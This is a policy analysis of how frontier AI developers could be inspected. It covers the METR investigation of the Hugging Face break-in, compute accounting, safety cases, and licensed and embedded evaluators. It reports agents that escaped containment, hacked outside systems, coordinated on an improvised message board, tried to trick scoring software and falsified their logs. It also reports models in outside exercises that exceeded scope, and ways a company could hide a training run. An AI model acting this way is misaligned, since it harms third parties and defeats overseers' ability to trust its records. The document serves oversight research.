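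| Incident files | What went wrong, and how fast did staff react? | They cover only what somebody noticed and took seriously | Look at alerts that staff closed, and ask outside victims |
| Decision records | Who knew of a risk, and why did they accept it? | Staff write for the file, or decide in conversation | Messages from the time, interviews |
| Staff interviews | How does the work happen in practice? | People forget, rehearse or fear for their jobs | Question several people separately |
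| Whistleblower reports | What has the company left out? | The employee saw only part of the picture or has a grudge | Pull the records that the report points to |

The company creates nearly all of these records, so an inspector should compare records that different people or machines made for different purposes. For example, a manager could delete a training run from the job log, but the electricity supplier's bill would still include the power it used.

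Training records can reveal a problem before it causes an incident. OpenAI found one only after the break-in at Hugging Face, when it searched the reasoning that agents had written during one of the training runs behind the main model involved. The agents had communicated without permission at a fairly constant rate throughout the run, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply as training went on, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The company also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An inspector who sampled the same records every month might have spotted the trend earlier, but only if they knew to look for it.

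Inspectors would need to rerun a company's tests even when it publishes the results. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. It suggested defining them using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). OpenAI also published its own models' progress on perplexity, but the figures come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. An inspector could make the scores comparable by running every developer's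 models on the same hidden text, but they would still leave out the gains from reasoning.

Companies can also lose track of their own models, even while responding to an emergency. OpenAI reported internally that it had shut down all work involving the models behind the break-in by July 23, and it locked up their weights. It later found another saved version from the same family still in light use, and shut that down on July 29. An inspector should therefore ask for an inventory of saved weights, then search the storage systems for files missing from it.

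### The Hugging Face investigation

Outsiders have examined a developer's records in depth at least once. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from each other and from the internet. Some agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

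On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits and published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why.

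The investigators eventually received about 1,300 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. They also had a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised, and they interviewed nine researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each dataset. They also could not question the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had encrypted it after the incident and withdrawn it from research.

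At first the investigators had only a fraction of the evidence, about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked through these transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board during the incident and supplied 1,196 transcripts. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent. Some transcripts had gaps, so they estimated their coverage at a little over 90%.

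METR describes OpenAI as forthcoming and gives no sign that anyone hid the missing transcripts. But an inspector who accepted the first file would have judged the incident on less than a third of the evidence. The investigators could measure how much was missing only because the message board separately recorded the same events.

They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In its technical report, published the same day, OpenAI described the agents as looking for material to help them solve their exercises. But METR found that many of the agents already thought the exercises were impossible, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it. A developer that accepted OpenAI's explanation might concentrate on keeping the answers out of reach,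 which would do little to stop agents from trying to deceive the scoring software.

The most important finding for future inspectors is that agents had falsified part of the log in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, so that it showed a false command or result. The cases METR noticed were all small, obvious attempts, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scoring software, not people. But METR discovered them only on the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them, and it could not rule out subtler ones.

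OpenAI has since recommended that developers keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which nobody can edit later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An agent could still tamper with a result before the system logs it, and the storage would then preserve a false record. Inspectors would therefore also need logs from equipment that the agent cannot reach.

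Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents made errors, including inventing differences between two datasets, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. A government inspectorate could reduce this risk by using another company's model and by planting known events in the files to see how many the model found.

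OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except in the places METR marked. METR also says it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its claims. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that federal investigators get after a plane crash.

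Under the agreed scope, the investigators did not examine several questions that a government inspector would ask first: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes would help. METR has said that an investigation that also covered root causes could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

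They also did not examine OpenAI's own response, so the only account of it is the company's. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test communicating in the same way. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. After a more serious compromise was discovered on July 5, OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, a day before the events that led to the break-in. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the message board at the time. An inspector with the decision records could find out what the on-call staff knew on June 27, whether any rule told them when to stop a test, and who approved the restart.

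### Finding an undeclared training run

An inspector who tested only declared models could miss an undeclared one, much as nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme. But a large training run is hard to hide completely, because it occupies many chips for a long time. The work that a cluster of chips does is

operations = chips × operations per second × seconds × use rate,

where the use rate is the fraction of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, with a use rate of 40%. In a day it performs

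10^5 × 10^15 × 86,400 × 0.4 ≈ 3.5×10^24 operations,

so it would reach 10^26, the threshold in several bills and laws, in 29 days.

An inspector can use this to check a company's declarations. Over 90 days, the same cluster would perform about 3.1×10^26 operations. Suppose the company accounts for 1.2×10^26 of them as training, 6×10^25 as serving customers and 2×10^25 as small experiments. That leaves 1.1×10^26 unexplained, enough to train an undeclared model above the threshold. With monthly figures, the inspector could also see when the gap arose and ask for the job logs from that period.

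The use rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. If the chips had achieved only 30%, the cluster would have performed 2.3×10^26 operations and the unexplained amount would be about 3×10^25, too little for such a model. The error matters more for a bigger company. A million of these chips would perform 10^26 operations in about three days. Over 90 days, misjudging their use rate by a tenth would shift the total by 3.1×10^26, enough to hide three runs at the threshold. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at large plutonium plants. The chips' top speed is also uncertain, since many chips perform about twice as many operations a second when they use less precise numbers.

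A company could also try to defeat the count by spreading a run over several sites, or by renting chips from cloud providers in different countries, so that no single account showed a large gap. It could train slowly, for example by using 10,000 of the chips in the example, which would take about 290 days to reach the threshold. Or it could describe training as ordinary use, because the attempts a model generates in reinforcement learning look a lot like answers to customers. An inspector would therefore need the combined accounts of every site and supplier, and would have to compare the claimed customer traffic with independent evidence such as billing records.

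Yonadav Shavit proposed a more exact method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a hash of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of its training runs, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask the developer which run each one came from. The inspector could then repeat a small part of that run to check that the developer's record was genuine. If a secret run used 5% of a company's chips, a random sample of only 59 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one used in that run.

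The method fails if the company owns chips that the inspector does not know about, so Shavit also wanted governments to track advanced chips from the factory onwards. It also fails if the company can alter the software that records the hashes. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programmes. They caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

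Baker and colleagues were considering agreements between rival countries, which is a harder problem than checking an American company. If Congress gave them the right, federal inspectors could ask chip sellers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers for their own figures. A monthly count based on those figures would be cruder than Shavit's method but would not require new chips. It would probably expose a large secret training run at a company with one or two clusters. At the biggest developers, inspectors could use it only to decide where to look more closely.

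### Safety cases

A safety case is one way to connect a company's separate records into a judgment about whether it should go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

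In a safety case for a training run, the company might claim that no agent will harm anyone outside the company. It would support this with more specific claims, each with evidence. It might say that the agents cannot reach the internet, because a team spent a month trying to get out and failed. It might also say that the monitors would notice an escape, because they caught nine of ten simulated ones, and that staff would then stop the run in time, because they did so in drills. An inspector can check each piece of evidence against the records.

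Inspectors should check the links between the claims as carefully as the evidence. Suppose an agent escapes in one run in 100, and the monitors miss one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in one run in 1,000. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be better at avoiding the monitors. If they miss half of its escapes, an unnoticed escape happens in one run in 200. Inspectors should also look for evidence that the safety case leaves out, because the developer writes it and wants to reach a particular conclusion. For the July tests, that evidence would have included the alarm on June 27.

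On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training that rely partly on safety cases. They cover how to train agents to stay within bounds, contain them and monitor them during reinforcement learning, but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" rather than making them a firm requirement, and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, The Indian Express reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the plan would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would be a large improvement.

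By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)). An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Later that month, the company's leaders proposed that all leading developers be required to show adequate safeguards before their models pass certain levels of ability. They left open who would enforce this and what role governments would play, according to InfoCom. A safety case that only the company reads can improve its decisions, but outsiders cannot use it to check them.

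### Levels of assurance

Confidence in an inspection should depend on who controlled the evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and access, roughly as the best outside evaluators do now. At the second, they see more of the company's non-public information, rely less on what its staff tell them, and assess the organization as a whole. The third and fourth levels move towards continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company were trying to deceive its auditors. At the fourth, the evidence should be strong enough to support a treaty between countries that do not trust each other.

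METR's investigation doesn't fit neatly on this scale. The investigators read the agents' raw reasoning and interviewed staff, which is deeper access than most outside evaluators get. But they had only six days, the company selected and retrieved the data, and whole subjects were off limits. Compute accounting is easier to place. An inspector who adds up job logs prepared by the company still partly trusts the company, while one who reads hashes from chips that the company cannot alter comes close to the fourth level. Congress could require different levels for different records. It could accept ordinary company records for data documentation and demand independent ones for the location and security of the weights, where a false record could hide a theft.

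### Inspection before release and continuous inspection

A check before release would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had built it for research and did not intend to release it. The Next Web reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not apply to it either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with California's law, applies its risk assessments to models in external use, but to internal models only "in some cases".

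Internal use can also expose faults that tests miss. OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work on one task for a long time, and the model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI withdrew it, wrote new tests based on the misbehavior, added monitoring and then restored limited access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). An inspector who arrived just before public release would have seen the improved version and might never have heard about the faults. Checks at release remain useful because release can give millions of outsiders access to a model, but by then the company may have been relying on it for months.

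Inspectors could instead visit at fixed points during development: before a large training run, before staff begin to use the model, and before release. OpenAI already has some internal checks of this kind. It required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model keeps to its developers' intentions, before more employees could use it (OpenAI). But such a check only covers what people know at the time. The agents in the July incident breached Hugging Face a little over 30 hours after escaping their test environment.

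OpenAI now has software that automatically examines a frontier model's internal activity as the model produces each fragment of text. It refers anything suspicious to other AI systems, which read the model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious security breach and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

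OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). This is weak evidence that the system works, because the company designed it after studying that incident. A September event is better evidence. When a configuration error let a model in training reach the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this was one case, and nobody can count the breaches the system may have missed.

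Continuous inspection would mostly mean checking that the company's monitoring works. Inspectors could stage fake violations without warning and time the response. Even if staff caught all of 20 staged violations, their true miss rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence, so inspectors would have to run these drills often. They would also need a live copy of the alerts, stored where neither the company nor its agents could change it, and a list of the work that the monitoring does not cover. They would have to know about each new large run before it began. Somebody would have to be available at any hour to receive urgent reports, which is one reason to consider placing inspectors inside the companies.

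Congress could also require companies to tell inspectors whenever staff let a test continue after a serious security alert. In the Hugging Face case, a report on June 27 would have reached inspectors two weeks before the break-in. An inspector might have come to the same conclusion as the on-call staff. The resident inspector at Davis-Besse, for example, knew about the acid deposits and did nothing. But inspectors who received reports from several companies could notice that agents kept building message boards, while staff at one company might dismiss a message board as an oddity of a single test.

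## Who would do the inspecting?

Three groups could inspect frontier AI developers: government staff, private assessors licensed by the government, and outside evaluators whom the companies let in by agreement. Only the outside evaluators work inside the companies now, and there are few of them. Government staff would depend least on the companies but would be the hardest to recruit. Private assessors could offer better pay than the government, but under the leading House bill each developer would choose its own assessor.

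### Government staff

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants government review to be mandatory, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department do the testing. Federal inspectors wouldn't depend on AI companies for business. Some tests also require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an examiner has to know which steps are hard, and the government classifies much of that information. Joseph Miller, the founder of PauseAI UK, which wants to slow AI development, doubts that companies will protect the public well enough without government intervention, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

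But an inspector who is independent of the companies might not be independent of the president. The administration that would run the inspections also promotes the industry, and in June it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market after the company refused a request. Officials could go easy on a favoured developer or be hard on one that had annoyed the White House. Publishing the findings would make such bias easier to notice.

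Recruitment is a more immediate problem. In 2025 the main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200, while Anthropic and OpenAI advertised many research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. The UK AI Security Institute, probably the strongest government team, offered its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 that year. It still employed more than 100 of them on a budget of about £66 million, so some capable people will take lower pay for public work. CAISI started with far less money, up to $10 million that Congress set aside in 2024 to establish it under its original name.

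King notes that the Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal 2029. That would be enough to compete for specialists. Hiring a hundred at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, leaving $60 million for computing, secure offices and other staff. Congress would also have to lift the pay limit, as it has for some cybersecurity specialists at the Department of Homeland Security.

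In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing systems in other industries and concluded that public bodies should do the testing themselves where the risk is severe, the information is sensitive and a company's claims are expensive to verify. For AI, they think public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access to the model. They would leave black-box tests, and audits of a company's security and management, mostly to private firms under public oversight, since private firms already do similar audits in other industries. Even so, they think a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of public employees. Three hundred of the specialists in the example above would cost $120 million a year, more than the total in the June draft.

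### How licensed assessors would work

The FRONTIER Act would give the main inspecting job to licensed private assessors, or IVOs. King argues that this would attract people the government could not hire, such as engineers who have left AI companies and veterans of the insurance industry. The idea goes back at least to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

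Under the July text, which Rep. Lori Trahan published on her House website, an applicant for a licence submits a plan to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan describes the applicant's tests, how it will keep them up to date, how it will follow up on faults and who will do the work. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry.

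The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. Those rules must require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue, and to check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The bill itself is stricter about the ordinary auditors who check whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The IVO section has no such clause, although the IVO's verdict matters more. The Under Secretary could add one by regulation.

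Each very large developer then hires an IVO of its choice. The developer must give the IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the work, including for models that the developer uses only internally. It may impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If a limit on access materially affects the assessment, the IVO must describe that limit in the report.

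The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will correct any faults, and the IVO has another seven to state whether the corrections are adequate. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the full report. Federal officials can demand the unredacted version. Both they and state attorneys general who have signed up to receive the reports can challenge a redaction as too broad.

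If an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must send a supplementary report within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

GAO would review the market every year, counting the licensed IVOs, judging whether they could meet demand, looking for barriers to new ones and assessing their independence from the industry. The first review would be of little use because it could come before any IVO reports. If the bill had become law on January 1, 2027, that review would have been due in January 2028, but on the timetable worked out earlier, the first IVO report might not have arrived until December 2028. The second review, in January 2029, could have had only a few weeks of reports to draw on.

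### Would an assessor go easy on its client?

A developer pays for its IVO and can replace it, so the IVO has a reason to please the developer. The problem could be worse than in financial auditing, where a large firm has thousands of clients. Probably no more than about six companies would count as very large developers, and one of them could easily provide most of an IVO's income.

King answers that assessors would have to compete, and that no developer would want one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. He adds that the Commerce Department could take away the licence of an assessor whose work was biased or shoddy. Competition doesn't help much, because a developer could want an assessor that is fast, competent and lenient. The threat to the licence is a better answer. The Under Secretary's rules must provide for revoking an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to fall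 short of the bill's safety standard, unless the IVO had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would encourage IVOs to report faults, but it might also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

Revocation might also be hard to use. If only three IVOs had licences, revoking one licence could leave developers with nobody to hire. Regulators have had a similar worry about accounting since 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed, leaving four large firms.

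The best evidence on this question comes from an experiment on factories in India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit from a private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. In a two-year experiment with the state regulator, the researchers randomly assigned roughly half of 473 plants to a reformed system and left the rest under the old one.

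Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians re-measured a random sample of about 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

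| | Gujarat reform | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed fee | The developer; the bill sets no fee |
| Re-checks | About 20% of readings, at random | Whenever the Under Secretary orders one |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | None, though an IVO can lose its licence for poor work |

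The FRONTIER Act therefore has only a weak version of one of the reform's features, re-checks. The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings but doesn't have to, and the bill doesn't require a different IVO to carry it out. The Gujarat researchers made their changes together, so the trial can't show whether re-checks would have worked on their own.

They might work less well because IVOs could profit from leniency. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lenient report earns an IVO an extra $10 million by keeping a client happy, and that the IVO's licence is worth $50 million. Leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence exceeds 20%. If a re-check exposes half of all lenient reports, and exposure always costs the IVO its licence, the Under Secretary would have to re-check at least 40% of reports to deter leniency. If officials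 assigned IVOs instead of letting clients choose them, leniency would win no business, and a few re-checks might be enough.

Lawsuits would add little to the pressure. The bill protects a licensed IVO from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that resulted from its wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. There is a case for this protection, because no insurer could cover a small firm against a disaster costing billions, and few firms might apply without the protection. But it would also remove the usual way of punishing a careless auditor.

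The Gujarat result also does not carry over fully to AI. A second technician can show that a smoke reading was false, but an IVO judges whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and two honest assessors could disagree about that. Re-checks of AI assessments would work best on parts an examiner can repeat, such as the score on a hacking test or the number of staff who could copy the weights. Random assignment and central payment do not have this limitation, so Congress could add both without settling how to measure risk.

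One reported plan offers another way to choose examiners, through a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that examines American securities brokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay fees. FINRA sends its own examiners, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI version could pay its examiners more than the government does, and developers could not pick who examines them. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so none dominates its budget. An AI body with six large members would depend on each for about a sixth of its income, and those members would probably agree on many issues.

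OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent assessment but has not endorsed the whole bill, CBS News reports. Developers might object more strongly if somebody else chose the assessor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". An evaluator who works inside a company can follow a model throughout its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier. It also argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. Apollo's business is evaluating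 models, so it stands to benefit from the arrangement, but the evidence in the previous section supports both points.

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on October 15 that it had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access. The six-person team has company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic seems to have conceded much of that control, at least for METR.

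Anthropic is developing three levels of access for its evaluators, and only METR is at the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest, where evaluators examine a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

It is harder to call the third evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would not meet the standard in an open letter from a group of evaluators, which argues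 that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and chose four organizations. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and the systems that monitor its models. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the company's tests for faults such as deception. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study what happens inside models during training, but mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is closer to contract work than to inspection. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI also considered buying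 Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The terms differ a great deal between evaluators.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Internal systems, much as the company's risk staff can | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved researchers | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety cases |
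| What they can't see | Customer data, legally privileged files, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope | Anything else, unless OpenAI agrees |
| What they can publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with confidential information redacted | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's programme does not give assessors employee-like access, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says of its own agreement. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, and Apollo has six people for four months. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI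 safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter worried employees from speaking up.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused. These rights let readers judge how much to trust a report that finds no problems.

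Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face was one of these. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could not tell the public or Congress, but it could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

OpenAI replies that the field has no standards yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce intends, by agreement with OpenAI, to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing this at all, since nobody forced it to, and thinks it chose good assessors. He also thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord, which asks for much less than Altman had promised.

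OpenAI made people more suspicious when it dismissed three safety employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and evaluators learn much less from interviewing frightened staff.

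Voluntary evaluators also have a version of the Gujarat problem even when they take no fee. Transluce is accepting no payment, and METR took none for its Hugging Face investigation, but both still need the company's permission to come back, which gives them a reason to be lenient. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not need that permission.

### Too few people

CNBC describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, and the same names keep appearing. METR, for example, is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI and is also investigating break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests. Of the six evaluators the two companies have named this autumn, only METR, Apollo and Transluce look like plausible IVOs for a whole company. The FRONTIER Act's independence test would probably exclude Accenture and might exclude Goodfire, and SecureBio covers only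 biology. The bill would ease the shortage a little by letting an IVO subcontract to specialists such as SecureBio, under the same conflict rules.

Even a good team can be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and still leave some unread. Six people may be enough to investigate a few questions well, which is mostly what the present agreements require. They are too few for the continuous checks described in the previous section, which would need somebody on call at all hours.

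Money could increase the supply of specialists, but only over several years, and nobody has settled where the money would come from. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. A compulsory fee on developers, which the government would collect and pay out to assessors, would provide one and follow the example of the central fund in Gujarat. Licensed firms, public inspectors and AI companies would all recruit from the same small group of specialists, so in the short run each could grow mainly by hiring people from the others.

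### When testers make mistakes

Inspectors can also cause the kind of accident they are trying to prevent. OpenAI (2026) described two cases from July in which outside testers let its models reach the public internet. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face that month, so it has some interest in drawing attention to other people's errors, but it published details of both.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise in which AI agents attacked a simulated network. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but did not specify how they could use the internet. The institute later found 19 cases in which agents had gone beyond the exercise. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another developer's models. In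 one, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that the other developer's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside companies. In the other, it put a server containing attack code on the public internet. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

Testers at Irregular, a private security company, thought they had sealed off an exercise and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The target's invented name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. It then found and used the site's login details. Irregular paused the tests, and the affected parties received a warning.

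Neither accident required an especially clever model. Irregular could have prevented the break-in by checking the connection before the test or looking up the target's name. The developers have made similar mistakes in their own tests, so these cases are not a reason to keep outsiders from testing models. But they show that a public body and a private firm can both make such mistakes, and that an inspector who switches off a model's safeguards needs better containment than an ordinary user does.

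The institute's monitoring worked fairly well. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the exercise began, and contained the activity within about an hour. But it did not tell OpenAI until August 3, six days later. New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state.

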